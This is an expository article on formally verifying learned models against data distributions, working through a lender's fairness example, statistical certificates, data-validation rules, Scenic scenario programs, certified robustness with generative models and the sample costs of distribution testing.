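# Formal specification and verification of data distributions, probabilistic programs and learned models

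## What it means to verify a model against a data distribution

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a program or piece of hardware meets its specification, a precise statement of what must be true of it. Engineers have long applied it to processors, device drivers and communication protocols. Machine learning adds objects that the classical methods were not designed for: the probability distribution that data come from, programs that make random choices, and models that are trained on examples and may keep changing in use.

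Jeannette Wing, a computer scientist at Columbia University, turned this gap into a research agenda. She presented it under the title *Trustworthy AI* in a talk in Washington on 25 September 2019, in a paper dated 14 February 2020, and in the version that the journal *Communications of the ACM* printed in October 2021. The three kinds of object above come from the announcement of the Columbia Data Science Institute's *Trustworthy AI Symposium* (2019), which Wing opened five weeks after the talk.

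Classical verification needs only a program and a property. For example, the program could be Java's absolute-value function on 32-bit integers, and the property could be that the result is never negative. A verification tool translates both into logic and looks for either a proof that covers all 4.3 billion inputs at once or a counterexample. In this case, −2,147,483,648 is a counterexample. Its positive counterpart is too large for a signed 32-bit integer, so the function returns the negative number unchanged. Random testing would almost never hit that input.

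### From M ⊨ P to D, M ⊨ P

Logicians write the classical claim as M ⊨ P, "M satisfies P". M is the program, or an abstract model of it, and P is the property. ⊨ stands for the logic and tools that connect the two. In Wing's example, M is a program whose parts run at the same time and use locks to avoid interfering with each other, and P is "deadlock free". With a proof, every user can be sure that M will never reach a state in which the parts wait for one another forever.

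Most programs interact with other systems, so engineers often describe the program's environment, E, and prove E, M ⊨ P, which means that M satisfies P in environment E. For a device driver, E might be a model of the operating system. Writing E down makes the assumptions explicit. If the real operating system does something that E rules out, the proof no longer guarantees that the driver satisfies P.

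Wing's formula for machine learning keeps this shape and puts data where the environment stood:

D, M ⊨ P

M is now a model learned from data, and P is a property such as fairness, robustness or privacy. D describes the data, especially the unseen data that M will have to handle after training and testing. The symbol ⊨ now has to include probabilistic reasoning. Wing's 2019 slides still used E for the process that generates the inputs; D first appeared in the 2020 paper. *Trustworthy AI* (2025), the notes of a lecture she gave that June, keeps the formula unchanged and still lists several of the verification problems as unsolved.

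### A lender's model

Suppose a lender trains a model that approves 60% of loan applicants from an advantaged group and 45% of those from a disadvantaged group. The demographic parity ratio is the disadvantaged group's approval rate divided by the advantaged group's, here 0.45 / 0.60 = 0.75. This falls short of 0.8, a common threshold.

Usage varies. *Ensuring Fairness with Transparent Auditing of Quantitative Bias in AI Systems* (2024) uses "demographic parity" only for the difference between the two rates, 15 percentage points for this lender, and calls the ratio "disparate impact". The 0.8 comes from US hiring guidelines, under which federal agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (2022) warns against treating that number as the legal test.

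For a lender, 0.8 is a convention, and the related law is changing. In April 2026 the US consumer-finance regulator removed liability for disparate impact from its main fair-lending regulation, according to the National Law Review's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026). *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports that two organisations sued over the change on 29 October. The National Law Review's *EEOC Sends OIRA Final Rule Rescinding Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (2026) describes a final rule, under review since 16 October, that would withdraw the interpretive parts of the hiring guidelines. P must still include some number, and 0.8 is the best known.

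To state P properly takes a little probability. A data distribution D gives every possible set of applicants a probability, the chance that the next applicant belongs to it. A sample is one applicant drawn from D. The lender's files hold samples; D itself is usually unknown. The expected value of a quantity is its average under D, with each value weighted by its probability. An approval rate is an expected value: score each approval 1 and each refusal 0, and take the average. The property then reads

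Pr[M approves | disadvantaged] / Pr[M approves | advantaged] ≥ 0.8,

where Pr is probability under D and the bar means "among applicants who are".

A toy example with invented incomes shows what a proof of such a statement involves. Let M approve anyone who earns more than 60,000 a year. Let D spread the incomes of advantaged applicants evenly between 20,000 and 120,000, and those of disadvantaged applicants evenly between 16,000 and 96,000. The approval rates are (120 − 60)/100 = 60% for advantaged applicants and (96 − 60)/80 = 45% for disadvantaged applicants, so the ratio is 0.75. This refutes P without any sampling. Lowering the cut-off to 53,000 would repair the model, giving rates of 67% and 53.75% and a ratio just above 0.80.

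The rule never reads the applicant's group, so any unfairness comes entirely from D. *Quantifying Program Bias* (2017) reports the same effect in results from FairSquare, an early fairness verification tool. None of the decision trees in its benchmark read the applicant's sex. Under a population model that treated the attributes as independent, every result FairSquare reached was "fair", but under population models with realistic correlations, it found several of the same trees unfair.

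### Why the classical methods fall short

Wing's first reason is that M and P are probabilistic. She goes rather far about M, describing even the labels on a neural network's edges as probabilities. In an ordinary network they are real numbers, often negative, and a trained loan model will usually give the same applicant the same answer every time. But P is a statement about averages and continuous quantities, as is differential privacy, a standard definition of privacy that bounds how far the probabilities of a program's outputs may shift when one person's data change. Logics built for facts that are either true or false have no natural way to express "45% of applicants". Wing's second reason is that M lacks the structure that proofs of ordinary programs rely on, because no human wrote it. In her 2019 slides, she concluded that methods over continuous ranges, such as interval analysis, suit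 the problem better than exact solvers for true-or-false formulas.

Her other reason, which she thinks may be more significant, is the role of data. If the incomes of disadvantaged applicants rise by 5,000, to a range of 21,000 to 101,000, the toy rule approves 51.25% of them and the ratio is 0.85. This reverses the verdict, although M and P have not changed.

A change in the environment model E can also overturn a classical proof. The standard defence is to include more behaviours in E than can really occur, which still yields a valid proof. A single distribution allows no such safe error, because its probabilities add up to one, so overstating the share of one kind of applicant understates the share of another. The nearest substitute is to prove P for a set of distributions, which raises the question Wing puts first: what do we quantify over in P?

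A classical property is stated "for all inputs". Wing rejects the obvious analogue, "for all data distributions", because a model is only meant to work for distributions that real phenomena produce. In the lender's case, if D can be any distribution, it can be one in which every disadvantaged applicant earns less than 60,000 and some advantaged applicants earn more, which makes the ratio zero. A distribution with a ratio of zero exists for any model that approves some applications and refuses others, provided that both groups can submit both kinds. The property therefore cannot hold for all D for any model a lender would want. It can be proved for one exact D, but that proof would not extend to next year's applications.

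The remaining option is a class of distributions in between. For fairness, Wing suggests the given dataset and all unseen datasets that are "similar" to it, under some formal definition of similarity. One formal measure is total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one event. Approval by M is an event, so the approval rates under two distributions cannot differ by more than this distance. The two income distributions for disadvantaged applicants above are 5/80 = 0.0625 apart, and the approval rate changed by exactly that much, from 45% to 51.25%.

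Suppose the lender, still using the 60,000 cut-off, will guarantee only that each group's distribution stays within 0.03 of the original. By the bound, the approval rates can then be anywhere from 57% to 63% for one group and from 42% to 48% for the other, and their ratio anywhere from 0.67 to 0.84. The model passes on some populations in this class and fails on others, so a proof needs a narrower class, which someone must then justify. Specifying D and showing why it should be trusted is a separate problem.

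### The learned component or the whole system

Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry used a similar scheme before Wing in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2017; first version July 2016). Verification takes a system S, an environment E and a property Φ, and returns yes or no, usually with a counterexample if the answer is no. This looks almost the same as D, M ⊨ P, but S is the entire system around the learned component. They think the component itself may not need a formal specification.

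Their example is a self-driving car. Nobody can define mathematically which images show a pedestrian, so a tool cannot check the property "the vision model recognises pedestrians". The property "the car keeps a minimum distance from every object while it moves" is easy to state and does not refer to any learned component. The hard part is then writing E, which must describe city traffic. Even the generous environment model fails here in practice, because it produces too many spurious bug reports. Seshia and colleagues instead propose finding assumptions about the environment that guarantee Φ and that the car can monitor as it drives.

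Wing accepts this reading of M as the whole car and then asks what one can prove about the component. Whether M should be the whole system or the component seems to depend on which of them the property can be stated for. Demographic parity concerns decisions, and the lender's model makes decisions, so P applies to M directly. In the pedestrian detector's case, the property can be stated for the whole car but not for the detector alone.

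Even the lender may need both views. Suppose the cut-off is 53,000, so that the model passes, but the lender's staff overturn one in ten refusals of advantaged applicants and no refusals of other applicants. The lender as a whole then approves 70.3% of advantaged applicants and 53.75% of the others, a ratio of 0.76. It fails the test, although the proof about M is still correct. Wing lists how a property of a component carries over to the whole system as an open problem.

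### Three strengths of claim

People use the word "verified" for claims of very different strength, and the differences matter more than the choice of tool.

Classical verification deals with claims that hold *for every input*. For the lender, such a claim might be "if two applicants differ only in income, M never refuses the richer one and approves the poorer". This claim involves no probabilities, so all that matters about D is which applications can occur, and a single pair of applicants is enough to refute it. Demographic parity cannot be stated this way because it constrains a ratio, which no individual applicant can violate. This is why Wing asks what a counterexample would be for a learned model.

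A *guaranteed bound* is a bound on a probability, proved to hold with certainty given the specification of D. The toy calculation produced one. For decision programs with linear conditions, *Fairness as a Program Property* (2016) describes the general method, which is to write D as a small program that generates people, express the set of people who get a favourable decision as a region with flat sides, and compute the probability of that region under D. Bounds for neural networks use the same idea but require much more computation.

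FairSquare computes lower and upper bounds on the fairness ratio and tightens them as it runs. In *Quantifying Program Bias*, after 900 seconds on one decision tree, it had bounded the ratio between 0.70 and 0.88. The property required a ratio above 0.85, which falls inside that interval, so the tool gave no verdict, though the ratio was still guaranteed to lie within the bounds.

A tool is sound if it never accepts a false claim, and complete if it always settles the question eventually. Even a tool that always answered "unknown" would be sound. The time limit stopped FairSquare from giving an answer but did not make it give a wrong one. For methods that rely on random samples, soundness has a weaker meaning, which is that the method accepts a false claim only with a stated small probability. In protocols where one party proves a claim to another, completeness means that true claims pass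 with high probability. *Probabilistic Verification of Fairness Properties via Concentration* (2018) presents VeriFair, a tool that samples from the population model and may err with a probability the user sets. FairSquare's guarantee corresponds to setting that probability to zero.

A *statistical certificate* is a bound computed from random samples that is wrong with probability at most δ. It needs no written description of D, only a way to draw from it. The simplest case is a test without failures. Say that M fails when it approves someone whose debt payments exceed their income. The lender draws 300 independent applicants, runs M on each, and sees no failure. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

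p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.00994.

If the failure rate were above 0.994%, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 samples would be less than 5%. The lender can therefore claim with 95% confidence (δ = 0.05) that the rate is at most 0.994%. For larger sample sizes n, the bound is close to 3/n, so lowering it to 0.1% would require 2,995 samples with no failures. A single failure among the 300 would have raised the bound to about 1.6%.

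The 95% describes how reliable the testing procedure is, not the probability that this particular model is safe. Someone who uses the procedure repeatedly will state a false bound at most one time in twenty. The samples must be independent and come from the distribution D on which the model will be used, and the model must be fixed before anyone draws them. The 95% applies to each test separately. If a lender tests twenty bad models, each with a failure rate of 1% and its own fresh sample of 300 applicants, there is about a 63% chance that at least one model will show no failures.

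Passing random tests also doesn't show how a program behaves on its worst input. Java's absolute-value function would almost certainly pass 300 random tests, or even 300 million. A certificate that it rarely fails would be correct, since its failure rate on uniformly random integers is one in 4.3 billion, but the claim that it works for every input would still be false. Whether that matters depends on whether inputs arise by chance or an adversary chooses them.

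Certifying demographic parity takes more samples than certifying a clean run, because the lender must estimate two rates and their ratio is close to the 0.8 threshold. *Fairness and Explainability in Automatic Decision-Making Systems* (2022) gives an example in which an employer selects 4 of 10 men and 3 of 10 women. The ratio is 0.75, the same as the lender's, and selecting one more woman would have raised it to 1. With 1,000 applicants in each group and observed rates of 60% and 45%, the usual large-sample approximation gives a 95% interval from 0.69 to 0.82, which includes the threshold. With about 2,000 in each group and the same observed rates, the upper end falls just below it.

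## How to write a specification for data

The toy lender's D consisted of two invented income ranges, but for a real model someone has to specify D. Wing suggests a random process that generates inputs, a standard distribution with stated parameters, or a program in a probabilistic modeling language such as Stan. She then asks what to do about large datasets that fit no common model. Researchers and engineers also use rules that a dataset must satisfy, trained generative models, and sets of distributions close to a reference distribution. Some of these forms only restrict which inputs can occur, while others give every input a probability, and this difference determines which properties one can prove with them.

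### Rules on a dataset

In industry, a data specification is often a list of rules that software checks on every new batch. The lender's list might require that no income is missing, that every income lies between 0 and 1,000,000, that no two rows share an application number, and that the postcode determines the region. The last rule is a functional dependency, which means that one column determines another. *PrismaDV* (2026) names TensorFlow Data Validation, Amazon's Deequ and Great Expectations as common tools for checking such rules. Their rules can also include rough checks on a column's distribution. *Evaluating Data Quality Tools* (2026) calls Deequ's rules "unit tests for data", by analogy with the small tests that programmers write for single functions. When a batch breaks the rules, either the batch is faulty or, as *Understanding Feedback Mechanisms in Machine Learning Jupyter Notebooks*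 (2024) notes, requirements have changed and the rules need updating.

Rules like these suit claims about every input, because they define which inputs may occur, and a program can reject any row that breaks them. They are too weak for demographic parity. The 5,000 increase in disadvantaged applicants' incomes reversed the lender's verdict without breaking any rule on the list. It would also satisfy a rule that the group's mean income must lie between 50,000 and 65,000, since the mean moves from 56,000 to 61,000.

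Tools can suggest rules automatically, but *Automated Data Quality Validation in an End-to-End GNN Framework* (2025) finds that these suggestions are sometimes inaccurate and often need expert tuning to catch hidden relations between columns. A newer approach starts from the code that will use the data. Code that divides by income, for example, works only if income is never zero. *Will This Data Break My Task?* (2026) describes a system that finds such assumptions and turns them into rules for Deequ or Great Expectations. It beat its strongest competitor by more than 20 points on F1, which penalises both false alarms and misses. The system discards any rule that the current data sample fails, so it also discards rules that would catch faults already in the sample.

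Even a complete description of the recorded data can leave out why the data changed. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) uses a model that predicts which subscribers will leave a music-streaming service. If recorded activity falls, people may be listening less, or a failed join (the step that matches users to their listening events) may have filled the activity column with zeros. More users are about to leave only in the first case.

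They then estimated the model's F1 score without new labels. Reweighting old labelled records to match the new inputs gave an average error of 0.01 for a simulated change in behaviour and 0.16 for the simulated failed join. A method that assumes the users have stayed the same and only the records have changed was off by 0.41 for the change in behaviour and 0.05 for the failed join. A D that describes only the recorded columns cannot distinguish the two cases.

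### A parametric distribution

Specifying D as a normal distribution (a bell curve) takes two numbers per group, the mean and the standard deviation, and the approval rates follow from a formula. In the toy example, disadvantaged applicants' incomes have a mean of 56,000 and a standard deviation of about 23,100, and advantaged applicants' incomes have a mean of 70,000 and a standard deviation of about 28,900. If we replace both flat ranges with bell curves that have these means and standard deviations, the 60,000 cut-off approves 43% of disadvantaged applicants and 64% of advantaged ones, and the ratio of the two rates falls from 0.75 to 0.68. The bell curve also gives about 0.8% of disadvantaged applicants a negative income, which violates the simplest rule on the lender's list.

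A different shape can reverse the verdict. Suppose half of the disadvantaged applicants earn about 33,000 and the other half about 79,000, which leaves their mean and standard deviation unchanged. The model now approves 50% of them, compared with 60% of advantaged applicants in the original flat range, so the ratio is 0.83, which passes. Broderick, Gelman and colleagues (2022) warn in *Toward a Taxonomy of Trust for Probabilistic Machine Learning* that a mean and variance reported alone can hide several peaks or heavy tails. They regard practically every statistical model as misspecified to some degree.

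Adding parameters helps only if there are enough data to estimate them. One of these statisticians helped build a forecast of the 2020 US presidential election, which needed the correlations of opinion and polling errors between the 50 states. A 50 × 50 covariance matrix has 1,275 separate entries. Past elections provided far too little data to estimate these, so the team had to rely on strong assumptions.

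### A program that generates inputs

A probabilistic program can describe dependencies that no standard distribution captures, and the early fairness tools already used small programs that generate people. The most developed example is a language for arrangements of physical objects, such as road scenes, which Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) present in *Scenic*. This program, adapted from one of theirs, describes a badly parked car:

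```
ego = Car
place = OrientedPoint on visible curb
tilt = Uniform(1.0, -1.0) * Range(10, 20) deg
parked = Car left of place by 0.5, facing tilt relative to roadDirection
require (distance from ego to parked) < 25
```

The first line creates the car that carries the camera. It gives no position, so Scenic uses the default, a random point on the road, with the car facing in the direction of traffic. The next line picks a random point on the part of the kerb that the camera can see. `tilt` is an angle between 10 and 20 degrees, to the left or right with equal chance. The program then puts a second car half a metre out from the kerb and turns it by that angle. The `require` line discards every scene in which the cars are 25 metres or more apart. Scenic also automatically discards scenes in which cars overlap.

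These lines define a distribution exactly, without a formula. Each run of the program makes random choices and so has a probability. Scenic drops the runs that break a requirement and rescales the probabilities of the rest. For example, if x is uniform between 0 and 1, then `require x > 0.5` leaves x uniform between 0.5 and 1. To draw a sample, Scenic generates scenes until one meets all the requirements. This took at most several hundred attempts in the scenarios that Fremont and colleagues considered reasonable, but it never ends if the requirements have probability zero.

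*Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) points out that this exact meaning lets a Scenic program serve as the environment model in a formal analysis. One could combine the program with the system under test and prove properties of the two together, but Fremont and colleagues sampled from the program instead. They trained SqueezeDet, a neural network that detects cars, on 4,000 images of scenes rendered by the video game Grand Theft Auto V. On new scenes from the same programs, 83.1% of the boxes it drew matched a car. Changing only the time of day and the weather in D, from noon in sunshine to midnight in rain, lowered the figure from 85.7% to 72.8%.

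A further test had a complete driving agent turn right while another car ran a red light. The property required the two cars to always stay more than 5 metres apart. In 2,000 simulations on each of two maps, the agent violated it in about 21% of runs on one map and about 17% on the other.

A Scenic program gives a distribution over positions, angles, colours and weather, whereas a car detector receives pixels. The game's closed-source renderer turns each sampled scene into an image, so a proof about the detector would need a formal model of the renderer too. When a scene changes over time, the simulator also supplies the physics, which the program treats as a black box. Each number in the program reflects an assumption about the world. The car colours in the case study follow real statistics, but somebody chose the angles of 10 and 20 degrees without such data.

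### A trained generative model

Some changes to an image, such as the effect of snow on a photograph of a street sign, are too complicated to program by hand. *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts* (Wu, Tagomori et al., 2022) uses a generative model G to learn such changes from examples. G takes a clean image x and a short list of numbers z, and produces an altered version of x, such as the same handwritten digit with a slant. The specification is the set of all images that G produces from x when the norm of z is at most r. The property is that the classifier labels every image in the set correctly.

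The task determines which changes belong in the set. In Wing's example, a detector on the road should ignore a dent in the side of a car, but a quality inspector in a car factory should not.

To check the property, Wu and colleagues connect G's output to the classifier's input and treat the pair as one network whose input is z. Existing tools can then check whether this network gives the same label for every z within the radius. The result applies to every input in the set and involves no probabilities. The method relies on G without checking it, since whatever G produces counts as a realistic change by definition.

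The obstacle is G's last layer. The tools work best on networks whose functions consist of straight pieces, but image generators usually end in sigmoids, S-shaped functions 1/(1 + e⁻ᵛ) that squeeze any number v into the range from 0 to 1. There is one for each pixel value, which makes 784 for the digits of the MNIST dataset and 3,072 for the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10. Wu and colleagues deal with them by counterexample-guided abstraction refinement, a standard technique from classical verification:

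1. Replace each sigmoid with a looser constraint, a region between two straight lines that enclose the curve.
2. Ask a verification tool (they use one called Marabou) whether the property holds for the loosened network. That network allows everything the real one can do, so a proof for it covers the real one, and the loop stops.
3. If the tool finds a counterexample, compare it with the true curves. If every sigmoid value in it is correct, the counterexample is real and the property is false.
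4. Otherwise the counterexample is spurious. For some of the sigmoids with wrong values, add a tighter bound made of two straight segments that meet on the curve, and return to step 2.

Suppose one sigmoid's input lies between 0 and 4, and the line bounding it from below runs from (0, 0.5) to (4, 0.982). At input 1 this line has height 0.62, so the tool may return a counterexample in which the sigmoid maps 1 to 0.65, although the true value is 0.731. Two new segments, from (0, 0.5) to (1, 0.731) and from there to (4, 0.982), exclude the counterexample and still lie on or below the curve. Because adding all such bounds at the start would overload the tool, the first round adds at most 30, and the limit doubles each round.

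For each kind of change, the experiment used 100 images that the classifier labelled correctly, with a limit of 20 minutes per image. The table shows how many images were certified for some of the changes.

| Change | r = 0.1 | r = 0.2 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, brightness | 99 | 96 | 89 |
| MNIST, rotation | 51 | 11 | 1 |
| MNIST, shear (slant) | 76 | 4 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10, fog | 84 | 64 | 11 |

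The classifier may still be right about an uncertified image, because the tool may have run out of time. The radii are also hard to interpret. G rescales z for each image, so r = 0.1 does not correspond to a fixed number of degrees of slant.

Refinement brought a modest gain. With one pair of MNIST networks, it raised the average largest certifiable radius from 0.139 to 0.157, while the average running time rose from about 8 to 84 seconds. Two training methods differed much more in certified share than in accuracy. Their classifiers were right on 78.7% and 79.5% of digits slanted by G, but the certified share at r = 0.1 was 37.0% for one and 73.8% for the other.

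Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee depends on the quality of the generative model, G. Earlier theory shows that, under favourable conditions, a well-trained G can, with high probability, produce an image close to any real altered image, but they note that those conditions may not hold in practice. Even when they do, the proof covers only the images G produces, not the real images close to them.

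Their experiments are further from real conditions than the title suggests. Software produced the fog and the slant, using code adapted from a robustness benchmark, so G learned to imitate computed fog. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) found that methods which help against synthetic changes brought little or no consistent improvement on real ones. That study measured accuracy and did not certify anything, but it is a reason to doubt that a certificate for computed fog carries over to a foggy road. The yearly competition for neural-network verification tools adopted the problem, and *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (2023) and *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) both describe a benchmark whose only shift is slanted MNIST digits.

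### Every distribution within a stated distance

A specification can also include every distribution within some distance of a reference distribution and require a proof that covers the worst of them. Total variation distance suits changes in proportions, such as a larger share of low earners among the applicants. It suits images badly because making every picture one shade darker can leave the old and new distributions with no picture in common. Their distance is then 1, the maximum, although nobody would notice the change.

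The Wasserstein distance measures how far probability must move, on average, to turn one distribution into the other. It is tiny for the darkened pictures and 5,000 for incomes that all rise by 5,000. *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts* (2022) uses it to certify accuracy and describes it as more suitable for such shifts than total variation. But a small distance does not by itself limit the change in an approval rate. If half of all applicants earn 59,999 and each of them gets a rise of 2, the average move is 1, and the lender's approval rate increases by 50 percentage points.

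Someone still has to choose the reference distribution and the radius, and the distance measure may be unsuitable. *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts* acknowledges that distances fixed in advance may not capture changes in weather, user preferences or facial expressions.

### Why trust the specification?

All of these forms make assumptions about unseen data. Wing asks whether these would be the same assumptions used to build M. If so, a proof shows only that M is consistent with those assumptions.

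Suppose a fault deletes every record with an income below 26,000 from the lender's files. The remaining incomes run from 26,000 to 96,000 for disadvantaged applicants and from 26,000 to 120,000 for advantaged ones. With the 60,000 cut-off, the approval rates are 36/70 = 51.4% and 60/94 = 63.8%, a ratio of 0.81. The lender fits D to these files and correctly proves that M passes, although the ratio among real applicants is still 0.75.

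Wing compares this to ordinary verification, where engineers also have to assume that E and P are right and sometimes revise them. As one solution, she suggests validating D with the tools statisticians use to criticise models, such as residual analysis and sensitivity analysis. The lender would need different data as well as a different method. A random tenth of the files, held back for testing, would still fit D, because the fault removed the low incomes from that tenth too. An independent survey of applicants could expose the fault.

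Careful checking of the election forecast caught some errors before publication but missed others. Before *The Economist* published the forecast in June 2020, the team fitted the model to the elections of 2008, 2012 and 2016 and found that trends in early versions varied too much from state to state. Some of the assumed correlations between states were also wrong, and the team noticed some of these errors only after publication, when certain forecast intervals looked implausible. Outside readers with access to the code and data also found problems.

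Checks on past data rely on the assumption that future data will come from the same distribution, which Broderick and colleagues call "often at least somewhat inappropriate". Independent checking can therefore show that D fit the population when the data were collected, but not that it will fit the population next year.

Wing also suggests starting with a D small enough for people to check by reading, then refining it, drawing on the same counterexample-guided method that Wu and colleagues apply to sigmoids. A short Scenic program is small enough to check this way. Anyone who knows roads can read the parking example and object that some cars stand at 5 degrees to the kerb.

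Fremont and colleagues did something close to the refinement. After their detector mistook one car for three, they wrote programs that held most of that scene fixed and varied the rest. They traced the error to the car's model, its closeness to the camera and its angle. When they replaced a tenth of the training images with images of close-up cars, precision on the general test set rose from 82.9% to 87.4%, while the share of cars found fell from 92.7% to 91.6%. This repaired M but did not change the general scenarios that served as D.

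Refining D is harder, and I think the analogy fails at the most important step. A computer can decide whether a counterexample is spurious by evaluating the sigmoid, but nobody can look up the true distribution of traffic. Deciding whether a scene that defeats the detector could really occur takes human judgement or more data, so Wu and colleagues want people to inspect both the generated images and the counterexamples. If D includes impossible scenes, some counterexamples will look absurd and someone can correct D, but counterexamples can't reveal the scenes that D omits. For example, if D leaves out snow, no counterexample will contain snow, and the proof can succeed even if the detector fails in snow. People tend to discover such omissions only when the system is in use. *PrismaDV* reports that data-validation rules are typically added only after a problem has appeared in production.

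Monitoring the assumptions at run time, as Seshia and colleagues propose, reduces the need to trust D beforehand, though in 2017 they reported success only in simple cases. Monitoring also works better for rules about single inputs than for distributions. A monitor can reject a negative income as soon as it arrives, but it needs a sample to detect that a group's incomes have shifted. The more detail D contains, the larger that sample generally has to be.

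## Checking a data distribution from samples

A lender who has written down D needs to know whether this year's applicants still follow it. Distribution testing, a field shared by statistics and theoretical computer science, studies how many samples this check requires. A tester is an algorithm that takes independent samples from an unknown source. With high probability, it must accept if the source has a stated property, such as being equal to D, and reject if the source is at a total variation distance of at least ε from every distribution with that property. It may give either answer for sources in between. Without this gap, no finite number of samples would be enough, because a source can differ from D by too little to detect.

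The basic theory assumes a finite number N of possible values. The lender can meet this assumption by sorting applicants into types. Ten income bands, ten age bands, ten debt bands and ten regions make 10,000 types.

### Counting matching pairs

The simplest property to test is uniformity, which means that all N values are equally likely. Testing whether samples come from any other explicitly given distribution D reduces to testing uniformity, with only a constant factor more samples. The oldest uniformity test, due to Goldreich and Ron, counts repeated values among the samples. Diakonikolas, Gouleakis and colleagues (2016) later showed in *Collision-based Testers are Optimal for Uniformity and Closeness* that this test uses the fewest samples possible, up to a constant factor.

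The test draws m samples, compares all m(m − 1)/2 pairs, and counts the pairs whose two samples are equal. If value i has probability pᵢ, a pair matches with probability Σpᵢ², known as the collision probability. A uniform source has the lowest possible collision probability, 1/N, because

Σpᵢ² = 1/N + Σ(pᵢ − 1/N)².

*On The Memory Complexity of Uniformity Testing* (2022) defines total variation distance as half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions' probabilities. If a source is at distance ε from uniform over N outcomes, the absolute differences sum to 2ε. Their squares then sum to at least 4ε²/N, because the sum of squares is smallest when all the differences have the same size. The source's collision probability is 1/N plus the sum of squares, so it is at least (1 + 4ε²)/N.

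With N = 10,000 types and 1,000 applicants, there are 499,500 pairs of applicants. A uniform source gives about 50 matching pairs on average, and a source at distance 0.5 from uniform gives at least about 100. A source that never produces half of the types, and is uniform over the rest, reaches this minimum. The standard deviation of the count is about 7 for the uniform source and about 10 for this one, so a threshold of 75 separates the two reliably, even though the sample contains at most a tenth of the types.

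Smaller distances are much harder to detect. At distance 0.1, the minimum average is 52 pairs, a difference that random variation hides completely. Getting the same separation as before takes 25,000 applicants, because the number of samples grows as √N/ε². Diakonikolas and colleagues proved this rate for the collision test, improving on the √N/ε⁴ from the original analysis. Their proof concerns the rate rather than the constant. Taken literally, its constant of 3,200 would require 320,000 applicants for the example above, where 1,000 were enough.

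The square root comes from the birthday paradox. Forty applicants form only 780 pairs, so the expected number of matches is 0.08 for the uniform source and 0.16 for the source that omits half of the types. Both samples will usually contain 40 different types. The tester has no list of the types the second source omits, so it can't tell two such samples apart.

### Two unknown distributions, and small deviations

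If the lender never wrote down D, it can still compare last year's files with this year's. Both distributions are then unknown. Chan, Diakonikolas and colleagues (2013), in *Optimal Algorithms for Testing Closeness of Discrete Distributions*, count how often each type i appears in the two samples, call the counts Xᵢ and Yᵢ, and compute

Z = Σ ((Xᵢ − Yᵢ)² − Xᵢ − Yᵢ) / (Xᵢ + Yᵢ).

If the distributions are equal, each applicant of type i is equally likely to have come from either year. The average of (Xᵢ − Yᵢ)² is then Xᵢ + Yᵢ, so every term averages zero. A difference between the years raises Z, and the test rejects when Z exceeds a threshold proportional to √m.

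The table gives the number of samples that each task needs, up to a constant factor. The last column leaves out ε and the constants.

| Task | Samples | For N = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform or equal to a known D, against ε away | √N/ε² | 1,000 |
| Two unknown distributions equal, against ε apart | the larger of N^(2/3)/ε^(4/3) and √N/ε² | 10,000 |
| Within ε/2 of a known D, against ε away | N/(ε² log N) | 72,000 |
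| Learning the whole distribution | N/ε² | 1,000,000 |

Reducing the chance of error takes few extra samples by comparison. In the sample-size formula that *Optimal Testing of Discrete Distributions with High Probability* (2020) gives for comparing two unknown distributions, lowering the error probability from one in ten to one in a million multiplies the N^(2/3) term by only 1.8. This helps a lender who repeats the check every month and needs a low error rate over the whole series.

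The lender needs the test in the third row, which needs the most samples. The first two tests guarantee acceptance only when the distributions are exactly equal. *The Price of Tolerance in Distribution Testing* (Canonne, Jain and colleagues, 2021) calls it unrealistic to assume such precise knowledge, since models are misspecified, measurements are imprecise and datasets get contaminated.

The collision test can reject a source that is close to uniform. Suppose one type makes up 1% of applicants and the other 9,999 types share the remaining 99% equally. This source is only 0.01 from uniform, but 1,000 applicants contain about 99 matching pairs on average, almost as many as from the source that omits half of the types, so a test with a threshold of 75 would usually reject it. A better test could detect that a single type appeared ten times, but small deviations spread over many types are harder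 to detect.

A tolerant test, which accepts small deviations and rejects large ones, essentially has to estimate the distance. All N types contribute to this distance, and a sample much smaller than N misses most of them. To prove that tolerant tests need large samples, Canonne and colleagues construct two families of distributions, one close to uniform and one far from it, whose low-order moments match, so the numbers of types that appear once, twice or three times look nearly the same for both. *Exploring the Gap between Tolerant and Non-tolerant Distribution Testing* (2021) notes that tolerant tests of most natural properties need an almost linear number of samples.

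If the test must accept up to distance ε₁ and reject from ε₂, the number of samples is, up to a factor of log N,

√N/ε₂² + (N/log N) · max(ε₁/ε₂², (ε₁/ε₂²)²).

The second term is the number of extra samples needed for tolerance, and it vanishes when ε₁ is zero. A tolerance up to about 1/√N or ε₂/N^(1/4), whichever is smaller, doesn't significantly increase the number of samples needed. For 10,000 types, that limit is roughly 0.01 at most, so tolerating a specification that is wrong about 5% of the applicants already requires extra samples.

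### Why the method fails in high dimension

The lender's 10,000 types came from only four attributes, and each additional attribute with ten bands multiplies N by ten. With d yes-or-no attributes there are 2^d types, and a uniformity test needs about 2^(d/2)/ε² samples. For 100 such attributes, 2^(d/2) is about 10¹⁵, far more than the number of people who have ever lived.

If the attributes are continuous, no finite number of samples is enough. Suppose a source picks points at random from a fixed list of a trillion points that were themselves drawn from a bell curve. Its total variation distance from the bell curve is 1, the maximum, because the curve gives any finite list probability zero. But a tester with 1,000 samples would see a repeated point only about once in two million attempts, and without a repeat it cannot tell the list from the curve. If the tester takes more samples, a longer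 list makes repeats just as rare.

### Testing only what the learner needs

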